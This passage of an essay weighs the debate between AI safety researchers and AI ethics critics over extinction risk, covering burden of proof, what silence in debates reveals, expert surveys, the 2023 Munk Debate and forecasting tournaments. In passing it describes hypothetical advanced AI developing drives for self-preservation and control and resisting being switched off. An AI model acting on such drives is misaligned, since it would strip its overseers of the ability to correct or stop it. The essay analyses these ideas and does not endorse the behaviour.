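A LessWrong post, *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, makes a similar complaint about Yudkowsky's "A List of Lethalities", which its author calls almost the canonical example of a bad argument. The author objects that Yudkowsky didn't try to organise the list into a single argument, and that it depends on assumptions that conflict with reality, including a comparison with human evolution and a very fast take-off in AI's abilities. The author still puts the chance of doom between 2% and 20%. This suggests that refuting the long lists would do little to settle the debate, since a person can find them worthless and still think the danger is serious.

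Gyges goes further and infers that people who predict inevitable doom don't base their position on evidence, because they haven't changed it. He argues that they should have changed their minds when modern AI turned out to need so much electricity and hardware that nobody could build a superintelligence in a basement, and when language models turned out to grasp human values fairly easily. The point about basements is a good one against anyone who expected a secret project to overtake the world in days. The point about values is weaker, because premise 3 concerns what a machine would pursue, and a machine could understand what people want without pursuing it. Someone who predicts doom can give that answer and keep her view without ignoring the evidence.

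### Answering one short version

Safety researchers reply to the complaint about volume that nobody has to answer everything. A critic can pick the strongest short statement of the argument and say what is wrong with it. Häggström's three premises would do, as would the summary, less than a page long, in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025). Unlike Häggström's premises, that summary includes a step in which an AI rapidly improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people.

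People on the worried side don't all accept the same short version of the argument. Barnett and colleagues wanted to answer their critics and found "no standard argument to respond to", so they chose the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as the closest to a canonical case. That was a reasonable choice, but their objections to the book don't automatically apply to Häggström, who makes a weaker claim. Likewise, objections to his three premises don't automatically apply to the views of Yudkowsky's followers.

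A fair rule would be for the critic to name the version of the argument she is answering and say why she picked it. If a safety researcher thinks she picked badly, it's up to him to name a better one of similar length. He can do that once, but if he names another after every refutation, she can reasonably stop.

The argument no longer exists only on blogs. Bareis and colleagues found 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI for their review. If each is 8,000 words long, a critic could read all 81 in about 43 hours. Swoboda and colleagues cite articles by Joseph Carlsmith and by Bengio and colleagues, as well as the books by Bostrom and by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. So a scholar who reads only academic work on principle would still have plenty to answer. It is harder to judge what she would miss, since peer review hadn't removed the loose definitions and unargued assumptions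 that Bareis and colleagues noticed in them.

### Objections in scattered places

Swoboda and colleagues found the reverse of the imbalance that the ethics side complains about. Academics had discussed the danger at length, while critics of the concern had written mostly in blog posts, opinion pieces and social media. With a few exceptions, such as Müller and Cannon's paper, the team found hardly any scholarly work that systematically argued against worrying about extinction. They assembled the case themselves from sources such as a *Nature* editorial, a post by Thorstad, and remarks by Gebru that a journalist had reported.

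They reconstructed the three arguments they thought most popular. The Distraction Argument is that talk of extinction diverts attention from the harm AI is doing now. The Argument from Human Frailty and the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, as their names suggest, are about people's failings and the chances they would have to step in before a catastrophe.

Their version of the Distraction Argument starts from four supposed effects of talk about extinction: more hype and investment, technology executives dominating policy discussions and pushing for self-regulation, companies directing public attention to future risks, and politicians writing laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. If talk of extinction has these effects, the argument goes, it distracts people from real harms.

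Swoboda and colleagues agree that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that fear of extinction attracted it. They think ChatGPT more likely drew in the investors and also set off the fears. They add that more investment needn't come at the expense of work on current harms, because it could also fund that work. They point out that academics, politicians and people from civil society signed the Center for AI Safety's statement alongside executives.

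This is a useful reminder that "it's a distraction" is a factual claim about cause and effect, and that whoever makes it also carries a burden of proof. Their reply is less convincing where they cite a paper on people misusing AI to make biological weapons as evidence that talk of existential risk needn't portray AI as all-powerful. The *Nature* editorial criticised the doomsday story about machines, and a critic of that story could still share every worry about biological weapons.

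Critics have two reasons for caution. Co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter. Uuk and his co-authors also acknowledge that they were less concerned with exactly what each critic meant than with a plausible reconstruction. A critic could reply that she never made the argument they refuted, which would put her in the same position as a safety researcher whose opponent has answered the wrong blog post.

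Some of the best-known critics choose formats that take a lot of work to answer. Bender's podcast had reached episode 36 by June 2024. If each episode ran about an hour, a safety researcher would have needed most of a working week to hear every objection, and podcasts are harder to search than forums. This doesn't excuse a scattered literature on the other side, but it weakens the claim that only critics of the extinction argument face an unfair burden. Gebru disliked reading the writings of people who pursue AGI but read them anyway for her paper with Torres, and a safety researcher could fairly do the same with her work.

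### Safety researchers who wanted journals

Some safety researchers have urged their own side to publish properly. In a 2023 LessWrong post, *Publish or perish*, Krueger suggested that staying out of journals protects researchers' territory, because newcomers have to come to them and nobody more skilled turns up to demolish their work. He admitted that this was cynical. Several readers disagreed because anyone can follow a link to a forum, while many journals charge for access.

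The readers disagreed about his main point. One, who had moved from neuroscience to LessWrong, thought its open comments were much better than waiting for reviewers to discuss a paper in private. Another thought that getting results into a machine learning conference would cut some researchers' useful work by half or more. A reader who wrote for both kinds of venue replied that people easily convince themselves they are making progress, when a reviewer would quickly show that others had already done the same work. *Against EA community received wisdom* makes a broader case for peer review, noting that it has spread to nearly every discipline and that governments rely on it because officials can't judge technical work themselves. That should matter a lot to anyone who wants governments to act on a warning.

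In *An alignment journal coming soon* (2026), Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel announced a peer-reviewed journal for alignment research. They planned to pay reviewers and have them write a guide to each accepted paper, explaining who it is for and what its weaknesses are. Such guides would reduce the burden of rebuttal, because an outsider could learn from one paragraph whether a paper was worth reading.

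The journal may not help much with the extinction argument itself, however, because the argument's three premises are largely philosophy and forecasting. The organisers planned to start with foundational research, such as the theory of agents and formal safety proofs. A reader asked whether the journal would take speculative philosophy, since most of the key questions are philosophical. The organisers replied that this was risky for a new technical journal, because seeming even slightly soft could hurt it. Another reader said the announcement seemed to be written for LessWrong and not the wider research world, and one of the organisers answered that this was mostly just how they talk.

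### Who has to prove what when the claim is a warning

Ordinarily, a person who makes a surprising claim must support it, and others can ignore the claim until she does. That rule is harder to justify for warnings, because waiting for proof can mean waiting for the disaster. When a neighbour smells gas, for example, the owner calls an inspector without first asking her to prove that there is a leak.

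The usual way to handle this is to compare costs. A precaution that costs C and would prevent a disaster costing L is worth taking when the probability of the disaster is greater than C divided by L. Suppose an inspection costs $100 and the house is worth $300,000. Leaving aside the danger to life, the owner should call the inspector if the chance of an explosion is above 1 in 3,000, and a whiff of gas is enough evidence for that. If the neighbour wants him to demolish the house, she needs to be almost certain it would explode, because demolition would also destroy a $300,000 house.

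The more a person who gives a warning asks others to do, the more evidence she needs. A request for independent tests of new AI models needs modest evidence, and the views of Hinton, Bengio and the researchers in Grace's survey are probably enough. The six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter needed more. A ban lasting decades needs much more, because it has large costs of its own. Gyges quotes Bostrom's point that everybody alive will die within a few decades anyway, and that superintelligence might change that. Someone who wants a ban has to count the lives that superintelligence might save.

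The formula goes wrong when the possible loss is enormous. If L is human extinction, C divided by L is close to zero, so almost any sacrifice looks worthwhile on almost any evidence. By the same reasoning, people would have to obey every prophet who predicts the end of the world. Anyone who uses a warning to lower her burden of proof must therefore show that her disaster is more likely than the countless others one could invent. Safety researchers try to do this with the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses and with experiments on current models. An ethics scholar who argues that this evidence is too weak is making an object-level objection, and she can do so in a few pages.

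Critics are being asked to read this literature as a precaution, and sixty-seven hours is trivial compared with human extinction, but it is a lot to ask of one linguist who has students to teach. Only a few people need to read the literature closely and report on it, as Bareis and colleagues did, and the rest can rely on their reports. Safety researchers can reasonably complain if no ethics scholar ever does this, but not about any particular scholar who is doing other work.

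The burden of proof could also fall on a third party, the companies that build AI. Drug companies have to show that a medicine is safe before they sell it, and under a similar rule for AI, the people giving warnings wouldn't have to prove the danger. Ethics scholars could apply the rule to hiring software and safety researchers to far more capable systems, without either group first having to persuade the other. The rule would need a standard that companies could meet. A company can run tests that a regulator has named in advance, but it can't prove that no future system will ever kill everyone. Regulators who demanded that proof would be imposing a ban, and they would have to justify the ban.

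## Whether declining to answer concedes the argument

A critic may have good reasons for not spending 67 hours on blog posts, but others may still take her silence as an admission. Häggström draws that conclusion about ethics scholars in general. He finds that those who oppose the concern about extinction rarely explain where the argument goes wrong, and that the explanations they do give "tend to disintegrate upon closer inspection". His typical example is a panel debate he had with the ethicist Virginia Dignum in October 2023. He reasons that these scholars probably have no strong counterarguments, because otherwise it would be puzzling that they so consistently present weak ones or none.

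Concluding that a person has no good reply because she hasn't replied is an inference from silence. Other safety researchers have reasoned in a similar way about other people. In *Facing AI extinction*, an April 2023 comment piece for *New Scientist*, Krueger recalls assuming that his fellow AI researchers had good reasons not to worry. After ten years in the field, he decided that their reasons were mainly cultural and historical. Several waves of hype had come to nothing by 2012, and most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence. They worked on narrower tasks such as self-driving cars, and when outsiders raised the question again, they dismissed them as ignorant and their worries as science fiction. In Krueger's experience, AI researchers often don't know the arguments themselves. His decade in the field gives his account some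 weight, but he is describing computer scientists, not ethics scholars.

People who say that a silent critic has "conceded" may mean that she has no good reply, that she has lost the exchange, or that the argument is sound. Evidence for one of these need not be evidence for the others. A chess player who misses a match forfeits it, but she may still be the better player, and the forfeit doesn't show whether her opponent had prepared a good opening.

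### What silence reveals about a critic

Bertrand Russell asked whether we should believe that a china teapot too small to see from Earth is orbiting the Sun, just because nobody can disprove it. We shouldn't, since we would have no evidence against the teapot whether or not it was there. But if a woman accuses her husband of an affair and he says nothing, his silence is some evidence of the affair, because an innocent husband would probably have denied it. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, explain the difference with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Silence is evidence for a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when the claim is false.

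Suppose 100 of 200 critics of the extinction argument have a good reply to it. Most people who can win an argument like to do so, so only 10 of those 100 stay silent, compared with 90 of the 100 who have no good reply. Only 10 of the 100 silent critics therefore have a good reply. An observer who initially gave a critic a 50% chance of having a good reply should lower that to 10% when she declines to answer. If the numbers are anything like this, Häggström is right.

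Now suppose that many critics object to the debate on principle, so that 80 of the 100 with a good reply stay silent. Of the 170 silent critics, 80, or about 47%, now have a good reply, so silence barely changes the observer's estimate from 50%. The result is similar if critics with no good reply also refuse on principle. If 80 in each group do so and the other 20 behave as before, 82 of the 180 silent critics, or about 46%, have a good reply.

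An observer may doubt that critics sincerely hold the principle. If she thinks it equally likely that 80 or only 10 of the critics with a good reply would stay silent, she should expect 45 to do so, and the chance that a silent critic has a good reply is 33%. So what people can infer from a critic's silence depends largely on how far they believe the reason the critic gives.

Whether silence concedes the argument also depends on how often critics without a good reply keep quiet, and Häggström complains that many of them don't. If 80 of 100 critics with a good reply stay silent, but only 50 of 100 without one do while the other 50 make weak arguments in public, then 80 of the 130 silent critics have a good reply. A critic's silence would then raise the chance that they have a good reply from 50% to about 62%. That could happen if careful scholars tend to refuse debates and careless ones tend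 to accept them, though nobody has measured whether they do.

Häggström bases his conclusion on a whole group, however. Suppose that either a good reply exists and every ethics scholar knows it, or no good reply exists. If silence is 80% likely in the first case and 90% likely in the second, one scholar's silence is very weak evidence that no good reply exists. Ten independent silences would lower a 50% chance that a good reply exists to about 24%. But scholars read one another and share reasons for refusing, so their silences may not be independent. If nine are following the tenth, their silences add almost nothing to hers.

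Young and colleagues tested what people infer when someone doesn't answer a question. In one study, 325 British participants read eight short dialogues about a politician who ignored a question about whether the government's tax policy had worked. They tended to conclude that the true answer was the one the politician wouldn't have wanted to give. They drew this conclusion more strongly when the politician was the finance minister than when he was a junior member of parliament with no role in finance, and more strongly when he was asked in parliament, where lying was illegal, than when a journalist asked him in the street. The researchers used a separate group's assumptions about the politicians to predict the participants' answers, and these predictions explained about 98% of the variation between the average answers to the eight dialogues.

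An ethics scholar who thinks that people worry too much about extinction is in some ways like the minister. She would like to say that the danger isn't real, and her reputation would suffer if she said something false. But many scholars may be more like the junior member of parliament. A sociologist who studies hiring software may decline to talk about superintelligence because she doesn't know much about it, in which case her silence is poor evidence about whether anyone has a reply.

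In the researchers' other study, 185 people heard that a man called Keith wouldn't say whether his colleague Carl had done something wrong at work, and then judged whether Carl had. Their answers didn't fit the predictions when Keith was Carl's enemy and would have enjoyed accusing him. The researchers suspect that participants thought Keith was keeping quiet for another reason, such as fear of how colleagues would treat him for getting one of their own into trouble. They haven't yet found a version of their model that reproduces the result.

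They also think listeners should usually treat "no comment", or a claim to be unable to speak, the same as silence, unless the person has a genuine reason, such as a court case. A principled refusal can be a genuine reason if the critic's conduct is consistent with it.

Weak replies are stronger evidence for Häggström than refusals to debate, because a principle against debating cannot explain why a critic who chose to answer gave a weak answer. But Häggström himself judges the replies weak, and he says his heart is "on the AI safety side". He also gives only one example to support a general claim about how ethics scholars argue. And a reply given on a panel or in a newspaper may be weak only because the critic had two minutes or 800 words.

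### The duty to defend a claim

A critic can know exactly what is wrong with her opponent's case and still lose the exchange, depending on the rules. The argumentation theorists Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst wrote a well-known code for rational discussion, which *The Rabbit In The Hat* (2002) reproduces in part. Under the code, each party must let the other make and question claims, and must defend any claim it makes if the other asks.

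The duty to defend therefore begins with the safety researcher, who claims that AI could end humanity. An ethics scholar who only doubts this has made no claim of her own. If she says she doesn't see why a machine would care about being switched off and then leaves the discussion, he still has to explain why it would, and he can't say he won because she left. But if she says only "I'm not convinced", he could fairly complain that she hasn't told him what she doubts.

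Many critics go beyond doubting the claim, however, and deny it. *The Opening Stage*, a chapter on the same code, covers disputes in which two parties take opposite positions on one question and each has to defend their own. *I Don't Have Anything To Prove Here* (2002) covers the case in which one party refuses. That refusal is clearly a fallacy under the code, but the paper also examines whether ordinary speakers always see it that way.

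So the wording of a refusal matters. Whittaker's remark that the danger is a "ghost story" and Bender's that superintelligence is "never gonna happen" are both claims, and a safety researcher may ask either woman to defend hers. If she refuses, the researcher can say she has broken the rules. When Hanna called p(doom) the wrong question for a senator to ask, she made a claim about what senators should discuss. Under the code, she must defend that claim, but she doesn't have to prove that extinction is unlikely, except to the extent that her claim depends on it.

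The code was written for two people who have agreed to discuss an issue, so it offers little guidance on how often someone must repeat a defence, or to whom. Referring a stranger to published reasons, as Torres did over the LessWrong bounty, surely meets the duty to defend a claim, but a scholar who has made the claim in a dozen interviews without ever giving a reason for it has not met that duty.

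Some critics also come into conflict with the rule about letting the other party speak. Häggström reports that the safety researchers he talks to almost never complain about ethics scholars' work, only about their insistence that talk of safety is harmful and should stop. He had expected each side to tell the other to be quiet, but the demands he found came overwhelmingly from the ethics side. An editorial that urges people to change the subject doesn't stop anyone from talking, so it hardly breaks the rule. A scholar who pressed a conference to drop every session on extinction, and also declined to say why the argument was wrong, would be much harder to defend.

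### When silence counts as agreement

"Conceding" an argument can also mean appearing to accept it. Sanford Goldberg's lecture *Assertion, Silence, and the norms of public reaction* argues that when someone makes a claim in conversation and a listener says nothing, the others may presume that the listener accepts it, unless they have reason to think otherwise. *Conversational silence, reconsidered* (Klieber, 2024) details Goldberg's reasoning, which is that a conversation is a joint project and a listener who silently disagrees leaves the others with a false idea of what they have settled. Goldberg points out that ten languages, from Latin to Icelandic, have a proverb meaning that silence is consent, and that some organisations adopt a proposal if nobody objects.

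He allows two kinds of exception. The exchange may not be a cooperative conversation, or the listener may have a stronger reason to keep quiet than to speak up. For instance, she may be one person in a huge crowd, or a train passenger whose neighbour won't stop talking. Objecting may be rude or burdensome, or the matter may be too trivial.

On this account, an ethics scholar who sits on a panel and doesn't challenge a claim about extinction can't complain much if the audience thinks she agrees. But she accepts nothing by failing to reply to a blog post she has never opened, because the post isn't a conversation with her. A scholar who turns down a debate and gives her reason hasn't been silent in the relevant sense. Unless her reason suggests otherwise, people will usually take her to reject the argument, or at least the way her opponents want to discuss it.

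Klieber distinguishes saying nothing from leaving something out while speaking about other things, and she takes Goldberg to mean the first. An hour-long lecture on police facial recognition that never mentions extinction is an example of the second. If leaving out a claim counted as agreeing with it, the lecturer would also be agreeing that the Earth is flat.

Klieber thinks even complete silence has no standard meaning. In one of her examples, a young woman tells her father that she and her boyfriend are getting married. He looks at them for an uncomfortably long time without speaking, and nobody present thinks he approves. None of Goldberg's exceptions applies, because the father could easily speak, the news isn't trivial, and nobody is oppressing him. Klieber adapted the story from her own family. Her grandfather said nothing when her parents announced their engagement, which is partly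 why they never married.

Tanesini (2018) argues in *Eloquent Silences* that silence can be an act of dissent, as when a political prisoner won't give her interrogators the names of other activists. Such a silence often means that something is wrong with the exchange itself. Ethics scholars say something similar about debates on extinction. They can make the point more easily, though, by telling the organisers what they think is wrong, which leaves the audience with much less to guess.

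Lackey (2018), in *Silence and Objecting*, makes a different complaint, that Goldberg's principle is disconnected from the actual world, where people often keep quiet because it isn't safe to object. Goldberg agrees, in *Silence Misinterpreted*, that silence under oppression typically reflects many things other than acceptance. But he keeps the presumption because he thinks it helps explain what is wrong with silencing people, since others then treat them as having agreed. A junior researcher whose laboratory depends on an AI company's money might keep quiet and be misread in this way, whichever side she privately supports.

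### Readers who leave along the way

The extinction argument could still be unsound even if no critic had a good reply, because everyone might have missed the flaw. For some two thousand years, people struggled to say exactly what was wrong with Zeno's argument that Achilles can never overtake a tortoise, even though they knew its conclusion was false.

Safety researchers can offer better evidence than a critic's silence if they can show that most people who study the argument closely come to accept it. The economist Philip Trammell has explained why that evidence is also weaker than it looks. People who aren't persuaded by the first arguments they hear for an unusual claim usually stop there, so those who study it further are mostly people who were already persuaded.

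Suppose that 1,000 people start reading a ten-step argument, and that at each step 30% of the remaining readers find it unconvincing and stop. About 28 people finish (1,000 × 0.7¹⁰), and all of them believe it. But if all 1,000 had read to the end and judged each step the same way, still only about 28 would have accepted every step.

The 28 also have a poor view of the 972 readers who left, because each of them rejected a step that 70% of the people who reached it had accepted. Having a majority on their side at every step can make the 28 feel very secure, but they would feel just as secure if the conclusion were false.

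The early steps of an argument affect how strong the later ones look. If the opening is implausible or its author is rude, the readers most likely to find mistakes in the later steps stop reading, and those steps then seem to have survived criticism they never received. An ethics scholar who refuses on principle to debate the argument leaves before the first step, so whatever refusing does for her, there is one fewer possible critic of the later steps.

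None of this counts against the truth of the extinction argument. People who dislike evolution are also unlikely to finish a biology degree, yet evolution is true. But biologists can show outsiders the evidence rather than rely on agreement among biologists. Defenders of the extinction argument can do the same by showing the short version and its evidence to people who haven't chosen to read it.

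Defenders reply to Trammell that the effect is weak in an old field. If people have found only ten arguments on a subject, an important one may well be missing, but once they have found a thousand, few are left to find, even if one side has searched ten times as hard. Anyone can then look at the arguments directly without asking who believes them. Some defenders add that their community is unusually willing to look for flaws in its own case.

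This is partly right, since some of the best objections do come from people on the worried side, such as the AI Impacts researcher who listed the gaps in the basic case. But age alone doesn't remove the effect. Philosophers have argued about God for far longer than anyone has argued about AI, yet belief in God is still much more common among specialists in the philosophy of religion than among other philosophers. The effect goes away only if some people who reject an early step go on to study the later ones, and hardly anyone is paid to do that for the extinction argument. If Trammell's account is right, we should expect the difficulty Swoboda and colleagues had in finding scholarly work against it.

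### What unworried experts know

If people who dismiss the danger had studied the argument and rejected it, their silence in any one debate would matter less. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested how well AI experts know the basic ideas. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about 10% replied, giving a sample of 111. They rated how well they knew four terms from safety research and four from ordinary machine learning.

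About a third of Field's respondents had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only the name. For instrumental convergence, one of the two theses behind premise 3, the share was 63% overall and 70% among academics. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Everyone knew what machine learning algorithms were, and all but 2% were familiar with logistic regression, a standard statistical method.

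The people who knew the safety terms were more worried. Of those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than disagreeing with it. That would support Häggström and Krueger, since people who have never heard an argument are unlikely to have a good answer to it.

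The evidence for this is thin, however. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it explains only about 5% of the variation in that belief. People who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about safety, which would produce the same correlation. The sample also included up to ten safety researchers, most from a fellowship programme Field belonged to. They were both well informed and worried, so they may account for much of the pattern.

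Field also tried giving people the arguments. Each participant read one of four short texts. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *WIRED* article on blocking malicious uses of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Participants' concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the warnings raised it no more than the *WIRED* article did. One would expect some change if ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, but the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people continued beyond it, so the test could easily have missed a small effect.

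Most respondents weren't familiar with the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed with the idea behind it, that sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control. And 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, even though 43% thought that people generally overstate them.

Some of those who disagreed gave reasons. One respondent objected to premise 2, writing that the current approach "does not lead to general AI at all". Another thought the real danger was slow damage to society from fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons, which is close to what many ethics scholars say. These are short survey answers, and Field chose which ones to print, but they show that some respondents had views of their own.

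The most worried respondents, in turn, knew slightly less about the machine learning concepts. A sceptic could claim, on evidence of about the same quality, that people fear AI because they don't understand how it works. Neither claim has much bearing on ethics scholars, because Field sorted respondents into academics in AI and related fields, people in industry, safety researchers and others, with no separate group for ethics.

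### Explaining the dismissal psychologically

Häggström concludes that ethics scholars probably lack good counterarguments, then asks why they dismiss the danger anyway. He offers three possible causes and calls this "the most speculative part" of his essay.

The first is habit. Ethics scholars often open a talk by joking that *Terminator* scenarios are outside its scope. Häggström suggests that they may only have wanted to sound sensible, but came to believe after enough repetition that the whole subject was silly. He supports this with a popular article on self-deception and cites nothing about ethics scholars. Repetition could equally strengthen the beliefs of safety researchers, who describe the same catastrophes to one another for years.

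He adds that a scenario's resemblance to science fiction is no reason to dismiss it, since the 1969 moon landing would have sounded like science fiction to someone in 1920. That is correct, but writers have also predicted plenty of things that never happened, so the resemblance is poor evidence in either direction.

His next explanation is that many ethics scholars, including Gebru and Torres, see society as a political conflict between privileged and marginalised groups. He suggests they may struggle to make sense of a danger that would kill everyone alike, and so seize on weak evidence against it. He also cites Andrew Critch, a safety researcher, who reported that a small share of AI professionals think the world would be fairer if everyone died from AI. Critch was writing from memory on Twitter, about AI professionals in general.

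Plenty of people who care about marginalised groups also worry about climate change and nuclear war, so their politics can't make global catastrophes unthinkable. Torres is also a poor example of someone who can't take catastrophe seriously. According to Häggström's own essay, when an interviewer asked about the way forward for humanity, Torres replied that "the hour is late" and that there might not be much left to do.

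Both explanations also assume that the critics are wrong. Psychologists can explain true beliefs as well as false ones, and an ethics scholar could as easily trace fear of extinction to religious ideas about the end of the world. Even good evidence for such explanations would affect only how far to trust a person's judgement.

In his last explanation, Häggström puts part of the blame on his own side. Safety researchers have often defended their work with longtermism, and he did so too in a 2021 book. He still thinks the longtermist argument is valid, but he now sees it as a roundabout way to tell people that AI may kill them and their families within years. Talk of people thousands or millions of years from now might even have made the risk sound less urgent.

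This is the most plausible of the three, because critics do attack longtermism in print, as Loi et al. and Westerstrand et al. did. It also weakens the inference he began with. If safety researchers gave many ethics scholars a version of the argument that depended on trillions of future people, the scholars' refusal to discuss it is very weak evidence about whether they could answer the plain version.

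## What happened when the two sides did argue

A scholar who refuses to debate extinction risk gives up whatever the debate might have achieved. Records of exchanges that did take place give some idea of what that might be. Other critics have accepted invitations to stages and podcasts, and forecasting researchers have twice brought worried people and sceptics together to argue at length.

### The Munk Debate

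On 22 June 2023, about three weeks after the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, four AI researchers debated in front of a sold-out hall in Toronto. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives the motion as "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio and Tegmark spoke for it. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute spoke against it. Each gave a six-minute opening statement and a short rebuttal, then summed up after about 40 minutes of open discussion.

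Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion, and 92% said they were willing to change their minds. The voting system then failed, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. Support came out at 64%, and they declared LeCun and Mitchell the winners. Six days later, Munk Debates posted a notice saying that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions, but three points is only the net change. The result would have been the same if 20% had moved one way and 17% the other. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* adds that it is unknown how many people answered the email. If 500 did, chance alone could have moved the figure by about four points either way, so the vote is poor evidence that either side persuaded anyone.

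The debate is also poor evidence for the legitimation argument. Two-thirds of the audience accepted the claim before anyone spoke, and support fell slightly, if it changed at all. But people who buy tickets to a debate on AI aren't typical of the public, and critics who worry about legitimation are also concerned about people who only hear that the debate took place.

A table of the speakers' positions in the same post shows that the two critics disagreed with each other about a good deal. The post's author, Karl von Wendt, openly favours the safety side. LeCun thought people could build superintelligence in the foreseeable future, though important pieces were missing, and that they would make it docile. Mitchell thought AI would remain below human level for a long time. So she denied premise 2, the forecast, while he relied on developers to deal with premise 3, the problem of aims. A listener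 could vote against the motion for either reason, but one who stopped believing Mitchell's forecast would have to rely on LeCun's confidence in developers.

LeCun and Tegmark may have been closer than they sounded. LeCun conceded the technology could go wrong, but said people can and will prevent that. Tegmark said people have to take the danger seriously to prevent it. Both could be right, because people can avert a real threat. The motion was only whether AI "poses a threat", and it did not distinguish the risk without precautions from the risk that remains with them.

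Mitchell and her opponents also talked past each other about intelligence. She argued that a superintelligent machine would understand what people really want. One reader of von Wendt's post pointed out that Tegmark and Bengio could have replied that the machine would understand but not care. In an earlier Munk podcast debate with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Mitchell had similarly argued that a machine that misunderstood incomplete instructions wouldn't deserve to be called truly intelligent, according to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*. The disagreement is partly about a word, because safety researchers generally use "intelligence" to mean skill at achieving goals, whatever the goals are. Mitchell should have been asked whether she thought a capable machine that didn't care what people want was impossible, or only that it shouldn't be called intelligent.

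She also said that talk of extinction distracts from AI's real, short-term risks. This reframed the debate, since the motion was about whether the threat exists, and talking about it could be a distraction whether or not it does.

Listeners misunderstood some of the numbers too. Von Wendt was a sympathetic listener who had taken careful notes, but his table originally gave Bengio's probability of an existential catastrophe as 10% to 50%. Bengio wrote in to say that the figure was for superhuman AI, which is premise 2. He had got it from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop, most of whom had little or no exposure to AI safety.

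Each side's supporters thought the other side had the weaker case. Von Wendt had expected Bengio and Tegmark to win easily. He speculated that Mitchell's flat dismissal had made LeCun look moderate, and suggested that Bengio might have done better with Yudkowsky beside him. *Munk Debate on AI commentary*, a podcast review, sided with Mitchell and objected that Bengio relied more on speculation about future technology than on evidence from current systems. A reader of von Wendt's post thought LeCun and Mitchell had made the best points, but moved towards Bengio because he already knew those points. A commenter on *Munk AI debate confusions and possible cruxes* called the format "generally terrible for communicating anything of substance and nuance".

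Von Wendt's advice about Yudkowsky concerned how to win, and following it would have made the safety side's case less coherent, because Bengio doesn't share Yudkowsky's near-certainty. But the debate did get the speakers to commit to positions in public. The reader who moved towards Bengio recalled LeCun predicting that large language models would soon be obsolete, but more than three years later, companies still build their leading systems on them.

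Mitchell has now debated the question at least twice, so she is a poor example of a critic who won't engage.

### A panel and a podcast

Häggström wrote on his blog about his October 2023 panel with Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, and judged her counterarguments weak. Dignum doesn't appear to have published her own account, so readers have only his side.

Her views are public, however. In June 2023 she told a Swedish news agency that the powerful people driving AI development were spreading unnecessary fear, according to *The development of AI* (2023), a translated report. Umeå University's *Virginia Dignum releases new book* (2026) reports that she published *The AI Paradox* that year and called for a more nuanced public conversation. On a Carnegie Council podcast, also in 2026, she argued that AI isn't inevitable, because people decide what to build. None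 of this is a refusal to discuss the subject. Like Bender's, her point about inevitability doesn't count against the extinction argument. Häggström reports a growing feeling among safety researchers that people may need to slow AI down as well as align it. Dignum could agree that people are free to slow it down, whatever she thinks of their reasons.

Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of longtermism, talked to Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse on her podcast, *Consistently Candid*, in February 2024. In *Émile P. Torres and I discuss where we agree and disagree*, Hastings-Woodhouse describes Torres as an outspoken critic of the AI safety movement. She says the two discussed why Torres opposes both people who fear doom and accelerationists, who want AI to advance quickly, and identified some of their agreements and disagreements.

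According to Häggström's summary of the conversation, Torres traces both camps to seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, which Torres groups under the acronym TESCREAL. Torres argues that safety researchers who now want to slow AI down can't be trusted, because they will join the race to superintelligence as soon as they think the alignment problem is solved. Torres regards superintelligence as an inherently Western and colonial project, and thinks nothing good can come of it.

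Torres and a safety researcher could both want companies to stop building superintelligence now but disagree about whether anyone should want it later. None of the three premises covers this disagreement.

The conversation and Torres's other recent work also had some effect on Häggström, who had thought it "patently absurd" to group safety researchers with accelerationists. After reading up on Torres's arguments, he understood them better and conceded that there was some evidence for them, since the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the statement on extinction and were still racing ahead. He didn't accept Torres's conclusion, and he accused Torres and Gebru of deceptively shortening Hinton's remark about bias when they quoted it in their joint paper. He showed no similar gain in understanding after debating Dignum.

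### Forecasters who argued for months

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risk from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included 89 experts on relevant subjects and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about world events. They worked through four stages of individual and group forecasting. The organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for giving reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

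The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, from any cause, at 20%, while the superforecasters put it at 9%. The gap was proportionally wider on AI, which the experts gave a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 and the superforecasters 0.38%. Months of discussion, with incentives for both groups to share their best arguments, did little to change their minds.

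To find out why, the institute ran a smaller study in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find the source of their disagreement. The 22 participants included worried people, all experts in the field, and sceptics, mainly superforecasters. They read new material and discussed it with the other side. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31.

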